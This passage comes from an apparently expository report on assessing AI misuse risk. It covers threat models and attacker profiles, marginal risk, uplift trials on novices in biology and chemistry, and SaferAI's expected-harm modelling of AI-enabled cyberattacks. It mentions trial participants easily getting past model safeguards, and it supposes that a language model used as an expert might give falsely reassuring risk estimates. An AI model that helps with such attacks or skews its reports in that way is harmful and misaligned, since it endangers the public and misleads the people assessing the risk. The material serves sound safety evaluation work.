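NIST then works backwards from serious outcomes, such as disruption of critical infrastructure or large-scale theft of intellectual property, to scenarios in which a model contributes to them. It identifies three ways in which a model could increase the harm:

- Automation lets the same attackers carry out more attacks by taking over slow work, such as gathering public information about a target.
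- Attainment makes their attacks more likely to succeed, for instance by giving them techniques that used to be too expensive.
- Accessibility lets more people attack. A model that could reliably coach a beginner through every phase would have this effect.

All three match predictions that Brundage and colleagues made in 2018. NIST adds scenarios from history and from war games with experts. Worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, caused several of the most costly attacks on record, so NIST suggests they may also be a high-impact scenario for AI misuse.

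Next, the developer looks for bottlenecks, the steps that currently hold back a particular group. The developer has to compare the model with the software that attackers already use, because they have automated much of their work without AI. A model that only matches an existing free tool removes no bottleneck.

Each scenario also affects how the developer should test the model. If the attacker would use the model as an adviser, the test should include a human user, but if the model would act mostly alone, the test can be automated. A model that usually fails can still be useful to someone who can try again unnoticed, but an attack on a closely watched system may allow only one attempt and so require a more reliable model. NIST also wants developers to consider defences such as email filters, and how the model and the defenders might adapt to each other.

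The appendix is more a procedure for building threat models than a finished threat model. NIST does not rank the groups or say which scenario is most likely, and it treats estimating risk as a separate, partly numerical step. Two developers could follow the procedure correctly and still test for different attackers, and the difference would be hard to notice unless each described its attackers precisely.

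### Describing the attacker

Developers' published descriptions of who might misuse their models are often imprecise. Zhang examined the frontier safety policies of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026. These policies set out how companies will test their most capable models and act on the results. He extracted every description of a person or group that might misuse a model for computer attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

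Some descriptions of attackers were quite specific. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. OpenAI defined a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft described an expert as having a doctorate in a related field. But Zhang also found unexplained labels, such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either domain, although they may still have discussed the risks.

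The gaps matter because several of the same companies say their tests should be realistic, and a test can only be realistic for a particular kind of attacker. Suppose a model solves a task in five of every hundred attempts. An attacker with plenty of money and time may be able to make a hundred attempts and pick out the successes, while one in a hurry may make only a few. Nobody can say whether the result is alarming without a description of the attacker.

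Comparing companies also becomes difficult. Zhang compares the problem to that of agencies that rate firms on their environmental and social conduct. The correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies assessed different attributes. He wants AI developers to describe their attackers in the same terms so that disagreements become visible, but he does not want them all to adopt the same threat model.

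Most of the companies that have published detailed descriptions keep their models' weights private. Zhang notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published any, although they have the least control over what happens after release.

The research organisation RAND has published one of the more precise scales, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It has five tiers of operational capacity:

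1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who take advantage of an opportunity.
3. Organised criminal hackers, and insiders at the company.
4. Organisations that are among the best at hacking, on a routine operation.
5. The very best of those organisations, on an operation they treat as a top priority.

RAND describes the tiers by the number of people involved, their knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. In the second tier, for example, one person proficient in information security spends a few weeks and up to $10,000, using personal equipment.

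RAND's tiers were designed for the theft of model weights, and a group's ability to steal a model may have little to do with its ability to misuse one. Google DeepMind argues in its own policy that the people a model would help most with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's third tier. A developer therefore needs at least two profiles, one for choosing its security measures and another for testing what the model can do.

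Zhang drew on RAND's tiers, terrorism research and other sources to build a scale for misuse. It has six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Uses existing products | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person, or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
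| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Describing attackers by separate attributes is useful because real attackers are stronger in some than in others. Zhang gives two invented examples. A radicalised graduate student has relevant training and months to spare, but little money. A gang of five has more money and technical skill, but knows little about its targets and wants a quick payoff. The two need different tests, even though both might be called "moderately capable". The student already has the knowledge, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps experienced participants to plan. For the gang, he suggests testing whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge over several sessions.

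Some of the tiers are based on data. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, Zhang's upper limit for low financial capacity. His evidence on time is less consistent. It combines 272 terrorism cases with figures from the security firm Mandiant, whose investigations found that intruders in 2025 typically went undetected in a network for 14 days. As Zhang acknowledges, the terrorism data cover preparation before an attack, while Mandiant's figures cover the time after an intruder has entered the network.

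His examples also suggest that the tiers are not yet easy to apply. He writes that the student has hardly used AI beyond consumer products, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but he puts the student in the second tier, which is for people who run models on systems they control. The gang rents its infrastructure, but he puts it in a tier that he defines by ownership. A sensible check would be to give several analysts the same descriptions and see how often they choose the same tiers.

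A more serious gap is that none of the six attributes covers the attacker's aim. Zhang deliberately restricted them to capacities, and his scope to CBRN weapons and computer attacks. But NIST was right to divide attackers by aim as well, since a spy and a saboteur with identical budgets will ask a model for different things. Aim matters even more for political security, because a security ministry and a large newspaper might score similarly on most of the six attributes.

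### The pre-mortem

A pre-mortem starts with an imagined harm and works backwards to its causes. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down reasons why. Klein thought that people who hesitate to criticise a plan would speak more freely when required to explain its failure.

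Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues applied this approach to terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. They examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. A pre-mortem of this kind focuses on choices that the developer and others can still change, whereas most threat models concentrate on the attacker, whom a developer cannot control.

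In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper denied that the paper was a reaction to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems (Pazzanese, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). He said it was meant to help prevent an attack or, if one happens anyway, to speed up an informed discussion about how to prevent another. Governments often legislate quickly after an attack, so it is useful to have some of the analysis ready.

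Casper and colleagues end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. This is a real improvement on most threat models, because later evidence can contradict a prediction but not a scenario offered only as an illustration. However, nobody can check these predictions until an attack has happened, and a single attack would be a very small sample for judging the method.

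In the interview, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He based these thresholds on similar ones in frontier AI laws. He thinks two features of such an event are fairly easy to predict. The first is the general form of the harm, since companies and government institutes already focus mainly on biological, chemical and cyber risks. The second is the kind of model the attacker will use, which will probably be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

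His expectation about the model is useful because it directs attention to safeguards and release decisions, but it rules out only one possibility, a closed model with good safeguards. After an attack, people would be tempted to conclude that the safeguards were poor because they failed. A fair test would require someone to rate the leading models' safeguards before any attack.

Casper's expectation about the form of harm partly reflects which threats experts have focused on. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as about as important as CBRN ones, and should hire terrorism experts to do so. Terrorists have historically preferred cheap and reliable technology, which supports this advice. A conventional attack planned with an AI system could kill more than 50 people and so meet Casper's definition of a major event, but the nine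 predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

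## Marginal risk and uplift

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to a baseline, which is what threat actors could do without it. A system can be useful to an attacker without adding risk if the attacker already has something that works as well. NIST limits its draft guideline to marginal risk, and developers often use the same idea to decide which safeguards a model needs. People who disagree about whether a model is dangerous are often comparing it with different baselines.

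### A framework for assessing added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wanted to explain why researchers disagreed so sharply about the dangers of open-weight models. They proposed that any argument about a particular misuse should cover six points:

1. The threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. The risk that already exists without open-weight models.
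3. The defences that already exist.
4. Evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. How easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. The uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis.

They then checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six left out at least part of this. Those six studies may still be right, but they cannot show by themselves that open-weight models have increased the risk.

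Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. In the first case, attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open-weight ones. In the second, users could adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, people without technical skill could then use the result, and there were already real victims. Developers cannot recall the weights in either case, so that alone does not determine how much risk a release adds.

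The first of these verdicts is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, but newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview are far better at finding and exploiting flaws. Because they stated this assumption, readers can see which part of the analysis needs redoing. They also acknowledged that their framework does not weigh risks against the benefits of release and cannot cover misuses that nobody has thought of.

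### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose 2% of novices can complete a harmful task with no tools, 5% with web search, 18% with an open-weight model that anyone can already download, and 20% with a new model. The new model adds 18 percentage points compared with no tools, 15 compared with web search and 2 compared with the existing model. The comparison with web search is the best guide to how much AI has changed the danger, while the comparison with the existing model shows what this release would change.

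Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the last kind of baseline. The company rated the risk from Beam, its first open-weight model, as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. As part of its evidence, the company gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan in a hypothetical exercise about a biological threat. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

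Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the trial could not directly measure the improvement over web search. The low scores still limit how large that improvement could have been. Because nobody can score below zero, Beam cannot have raised this group's average by more than 0.4 points. The small size of the groups is a greater weakness, because if one user in 20 could succeed with a model's help, a group of ten would include no such user about 60% of the time.

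Several closed-model developers also compare their models with competitors' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company might relax its safeguards because a competitor had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that this would add little to the total risk. If attackers can easily switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, strict safeguards on the original model stop few of them and inconvenience its legitimate users.

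### Many small increments

The usual objection to this approach is that small increases add up. Suppose a developer accepts any new model that raises novices' success rate by less than two percentage points over the best model already available. Ten models in a row could each add 1.5 points, taking the rate from 5% to 20%, and all would pass. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that the total risk can become unacceptable even though each model looks incrementally safe. It also notes that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

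The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* makes the objection more bluntly. A developer whose next model would add too much risk can release several intermediate models and reach the same point in smaller steps. Multiple developers make this worse, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month together add 10%.

A reader replied to the post that developers do not contribute equally, because most of the danger comes from the first one to build a dangerous system. The reader was discussing AI that could kill everyone, but the reasoning also applies to misuse. Once one open-weight model has given attackers a harmful ability, a tenth model with the same ability adds little. The reply is good when an ability appears suddenly. When the ability grows gradually, as in the example of the ten models, no single release is the first dangerous one, so the objection still holds.

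OpenAI's framework offered some protection against a race to the bottom by committing the company to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor in question and to acknowledge any reduction publicly. However, Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can accurately judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, since companies struggle to assess their own. They also point out that relaxing safeguards leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For instance, the risk must not grow with the number of users, and attackers must not be able to do more by combining two models than with either alone.

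Developers could avoid much of the problem by reporting two comparisons, one with the models already available and one with a fixed baseline such as the technology of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes fixed historical standards and marginal risk as two approaches that developers navigate between, but a company can use both. The fixed comparison would have shown the whole rise from 5% to 20%. An individual developer would still not know from it how to respond, because withholding the eleventh model would leave the first ten in use.

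### How a human uplift trial works

Uplift is how much an AI system improves a threat actor's performance. The most direct way to measure it is to give two groups the same task and let only one use the system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which a trial may not find.

Three other trials compared AI with web search. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. The researchers came from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in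 Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little training to write attack plans, which nobody carried out. Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights ran this last trial jointly.

| Trial | Participants | Time | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Web search | Accuracy of answers |
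| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks | Web search | Completed laboratory tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | One or two planning stages | Web search | Experts' ratings of plans |
| Reflection AI | 20 | Five hours | Another AI model | Expert's score for a plan |

Participants should resemble the attacker in the threat model. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they look for people with similar skills. Hong and colleagues accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum level of training and, in three of their four domains, a minimum. Motivation is harder to match. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that the right incentives may dramatically change how well participants perform. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with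 a bonus for staying to the end.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is more able than the other. With very small groups, researchers may instead have each person work under both conditions, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their participants. The other 47 each worked either with AI or without it.

The comparison group normally has web search because a real attacker would have it too. Keeping this group from using AI has become difficult, since search engines now display AI-written answers and participants can use a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the web group still admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. AI use in the comparison group tends to hide uplift because it makes the two groups more alike.

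Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so their trial came closer to measuring the models' capabilities than the help people would get from a protected product. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is only moderate evidence that the safeguards were weak, since participants were answering test questions and the models may have had little reason to refuse some of them.

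An uplift study can record each participant's outcome as success or failure, but this discards a lot of information when most participants fail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points in the work and observing how participants use the AI. Experts should judge written plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

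Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift in advance. AI had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for people who revised a plan they had written without AI. Such a rule prevents a company from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the results, but a finding of "no material uplift" under it does not rule out some uplift.

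### Large gains at the computer

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with web search (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with web search and just over 17% with AI, which is closer to three and a half times as high. The odds ratio is larger because odds are successes divided by failures, so they rise faster than the percentage of successes.

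Even a correct ratio is hard to interpret without the starting success rate. A rise from 5% to 20% is fourfold, and so is a rise from 20% to 80%. Among 1,000 people who attempt the task, the first adds 150 successes and the second adds 600. The odds ratios also differ, at 4.75 and 16.

The starting level matters even more when an attack requires several steps. If an attack has four independent steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 5% to 20%, the chance of completing all four rises from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 625. If AI instead raises the chance at each step from 20% to 80%, the overall chance rises from 1 in 625 to about 41%. Both are 256-fold increases, but in the first case the attack still almost always fails.

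The gain in the study was still large, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets of tasks. In the exception, the web group scored slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.53. Every participant had been given the scientific paper the task was based on, and the researchers suggest that AI helped less because nobody had to find the source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is weak evidence.

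Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than novices using them, scoring 0.49 on one set where novices with AI scored 0.25. People who learned to use the models better, or trusted them more, might therefore gain more than these participants did.

### Smaller gains in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues found no such improvement in physical work. Their main measure was completion of a core sequence of three laboratory tasks, which 4 of 77 people with AI completed (5.2%), against 5 of 76 with web search (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

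The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% with web search and 40% with AI. They estimated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. A null result from such a trial is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a modest one.

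Other parts of the data suggest that AI helped somewhat. After the trial, the researchers combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. Participants with AI, however, rated it less helpful at the end than near the beginning, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

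*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is plausible because a model cannot do the physical work, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures. Both used models from around mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones, so neither measures how much help a novice could get today.

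The later trial by Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release model and found material uplift for radiological plans but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instruction, depending on the domain, as equal to a specialist teacher's. A model can therefore give excellent instructions without meeting a strict standard for uplift. In response, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and reported that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the ratings are experts' predictions of what would have worked.

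### Is safety a property of a model?

All these trials study a model's effect on one part of an attack. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the six-step framework, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that examining a model alone usually cannot show whether it is safe, because so much depends on the rest of the attack and its setting.

The main example is phishing. A phishing email may say only that a project deadline is near and that the recipient should open an attachment. The attachment does the damage, and the model that writes the email is not given it. A model could not refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones. Likewise, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

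Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They argue that dangerous information is already on the internet and that the difficult steps come later, in obtaining materials, working in a laboratory and using the result to cause harm. A model might help with some of those steps, but most of the questions involved would be about ordinary biology. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as scanners that check emails regardless of who or what wrote them.

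They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also listed non-consensual sexual images of adults at first, but withdrew that exception because a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented. A developer can still have the model refuse all sexual images, which inconveniences users much less than refusing all emails. This correction makes their position more practical, because it shows that the case for refusals in the model depends on how many legitimate requests they would block. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* similarly replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that developers have to decide case by case.

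A stronger reply is that a lack of skill is sometimes what holds an attacker back, as Karnofsky argues about biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the need for specialised expertise as historically one of the most important barriers to such weapons. A model that supplies the missing skill can remove the last obstacle, even though it contributes only one part of the attack.

The laboratory trial gives each side some support. Hong and colleagues provided the equipment, the materials and unlimited attempts, and the web group could look up anything. Nearly everyone still failed the core sequence, so information was not enough, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued. But most participants still seem to have lacked skill, and although the trial did not show that the models of mid-2025 could supply it, later models might. It is also hard to predict which steps will be difficult.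 The researchers had expected one of the three tasks in the core sequence to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the web group completed it.

The harm a model causes depends on the context in which it is used, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but its capabilities are a property of the model that a developer can measure before release. A company that runs its own model can also learn some of that context, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about the user's purpose than any single request. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see those requests, so its assessment before release has to rely more on the model's capabilities and the obstacles an attacker would still face.

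## Estimating misuse risk in numbers

An uplift trial can show that an AI model helps people with a task, but not how much harm that help would cause. The harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try and how much damage each successful attack would do. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published two reports that combine these factors into a single estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

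### The expected-harm formula

For each kind of attack, the method multiplies four factors:

*expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success*

"Expected" here means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected harm as a guaranteed loss of $10 million.

AI can change all four factors, and modest changes multiply. The figures in this example are invented:

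| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| **Expected annual harm** | **$10 million** | **$25.7 million** | **about 2.6** |

The expected harm becomes about 2.6 times as large, even though no factor rises by more than half. A trial that measured only the probability of success would have shown its 1.3-fold increase but missed the increases in the other factors.

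### The six steps

The first step is to choose which attacks to model. SaferAI combined the types of attacker, target and method in existing taxonomies, which gave 560 possibilities. It dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and kept only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This left nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. SaferAI classified the attackers using RAND's five tiers. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended organisations.

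Next, the researchers build a risk model for each scenario. They break the attack into the steps an attacker must complete, because an expert can judge the probability of one step more easily than that of a whole attack. They take these steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Murray and colleagues point out that a risk model can be too detailed, because an expert who considers the attack as a whole may allow for routes that the model leaves out.

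The third step is to set the baseline, using past incidents and statistics from before attackers widely used AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one risk model before sending it to him, and he objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers would catch large errors, although the researchers tested only one reviewer.

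The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do. SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Uplift trials and red-teaming would give fuller evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply to one model. Anyone can run a benchmark cheaply on each new model.

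No data connect success at hacking puzzles with the number or success of real attacks, so the fifth step relies on expert judgement. Researchers ask each expert to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest an AI model can reliably complete, and to estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that model. SaferAI collected the answers with a version of the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates in several rounds and can revise them after seeing anonymised feedback from the group. In SaferAI's version, they estimate alone, discuss their reasons together and then estimate alone again. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them.

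Estimating misuse risk in numbers takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The scenario had ten factors, counting each step of the attack separately, so estimating every factor at five levels of AI capability would mean 50 estimates per expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

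In the last step, SaferAI combines the estimates by representing each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Arrows lead from the benchmark results to the factors and from the factors to the total harm. The network also records how strong each effect is, such as how likely a step is to succeed if the attacker's AI model can solve a certain puzzle.

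A Monte Carlo simulation then turns the experts' ranges into a range for the total. It draws a random value for each factor, choosing values the expert thought likely more often, and calculates the harm. It repeats this many times. If a tenth of the results are above $50 million, the estimated chance that the expected annual harm is above that amount is 10%. Each result uses values from only one expert, so the simulation never combines one person's pessimism about attackers with another's optimism about damage.

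### Results for nine kinds of attack

With the best AI models of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could complete every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios, and neither the least nor the most skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

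SaferAI selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of how many kinds of attack AI makes worse. The estimated harm fell below the baseline in the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but these results need caution too. One reason for the lower estimates was that the simulated experts predicted that current AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers. The other was that the baseline ranges included some very high values, which raised the average, while the language model often produced narrower ranges without them. The average could therefore fall even where the language model predicted that AI would make little difference.

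The phishing result has a different weakness. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, so the scores are weak evidence of the skill that matters most in phishing. Experiments on personalised emails support the conclusion that AI makes phishing cheaper, but they don't support any particular figure for the harm.

In the ransomware study, the nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. A few answers were odd, such as one expert's value that was three times lower than the baseline and another's identical values for every level of AI capability.

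For the same scenario, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The experts' estimate may not be more accurate, because a few extremely high values pulled their average above the middle half of the simulated results. If it is more accurate, the estimates for the other eight scenarios are probably too low, a possibility that Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

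They describe all their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. They think the results can still help people decide which risks and defences deserve attention first.

### What numbers make possible

A numerical estimate lets people compare mitigations. In the invented example, suppose one safeguard prevents AI from attracting new attackers, and another prevents it from increasing the number of attempts each attacker makes. The first would reduce the expected harm from $25.7 million to $21.5 million, and the second would reduce it to $17.2 million. Because the factors are multiplied together, the second safeguard would remain better even if the estimate of damage per success were badly wrong.

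A comparison can therefore be reliable even when the estimated total is not. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, similarly notes that two risk models may give very different figures for annual damage but rank the same mitigations in the same order. For many decisions, the order is what matters. Several people who wrote the paper, including Malcolm Murray, also worked on the SaferAI reports, so they want this kind of modelling to succeed, but they are frank about its problems.

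Numbers also help people find out where they disagree. Two experts who both expect AI to give attackers "significant" help may have very different amounts in mind. Estimating each factor may show them that they agree about the probability of success but differ tenfold on the number of attackers. The ransomware study found the widest disagreement in the quantities, which suggests that better data on the number of attackers and how often they strike would reduce the uncertainty more than another test of hacking skill.

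Events can also show that a number was wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and nothing visible happens, its developers have to explain why, whereas almost any outcome is compatible with a predicted "significant" increase. SaferAI hopes that regulators will eventually be able to set numerical limits, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation engineers can test parts and study a long record of flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI misuse.

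### Thin data and false precision

Even the baseline for cybercrime is very uncertain, because victims often conceal attacks to protect their reputations and attackers seldom publicise their failures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. The two figures measure different things, but a risk analyst has to choose one or adjust between them, and the choice affects every later dollar figure.

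Disasters that have never happened are even harder to estimate. On its *Threat Modeling* page, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes one of its risk models, which covers a cyberattack that leaves around 100 million Americans without power for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. SaferAI's method is poorly suited to such extremes because it uses experts' estimates of average values. Where rare disasters account for much of the expected harm, the method will probably underestimate the total, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those disasters separately.

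Benchmarks become outdated quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and the best models reached roughly 60% that autumn. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench under SaferAI's own rule that an indicator must still distinguish between AI models. SaferAI's "state of the art" figures describe models much weaker than today's. SaferAI also gave figures for a future model that could solve both benchmarks completely, but within nine months the best models had nearly done so on Cybench.

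Errors multiply just as increases do. If each of the four ratios is 20% too high, the estimated increase in harm will be about twice as large as it should be. Adding detail may not help, because every new factor needs its own estimate and may depend on the others. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairwise correlations to estimate from ten to 45. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at the rest, but most risk models treat the steps' uncertainties as independent. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the available data justify very detailed risk models, which may give a false sense of accuracy.

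Using language models as experts saves time, but it is circular because the estimates of AI's danger come from an AI model. Its training data may contain the same mistaken assumptions as the public debate, and a capable model might have learned to give reassuring answers. Human experts have biases too, and few people know enough about both AI and computer crime. A fair test would compare both groups' estimates with real outcomes, but there are hardly any. Close agreement between the two groups would show only that language models can replace human experts, not that either is accurate.

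It is also hard to tell whether the total is too high or too low. SaferAI left out most kinds of attack, which is why many workshop participants regarded such estimates as lower bounds. But SaferAI also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, despite any safeguards, and that defenders do not use AI to improve their defences. Both assumptions raise the estimate, so calling it a lower bound is too confident, especially for a closed model with good safeguards.

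### Other estimates in 2026

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the expected-harm approach to AI companies' capability thresholds. Without counting any benefit to defenders, they estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. About 73% of this came from common attacks by less skilled criminals, such as phishing. If defensive AI prevented half of the harm from these common attacks, the total would fall to about $43 billion. The researchers chose illustrative values for the attack volumes, success rates and effects of restricting access, and did not run a Monte Carlo simulation to show the uncertainty.

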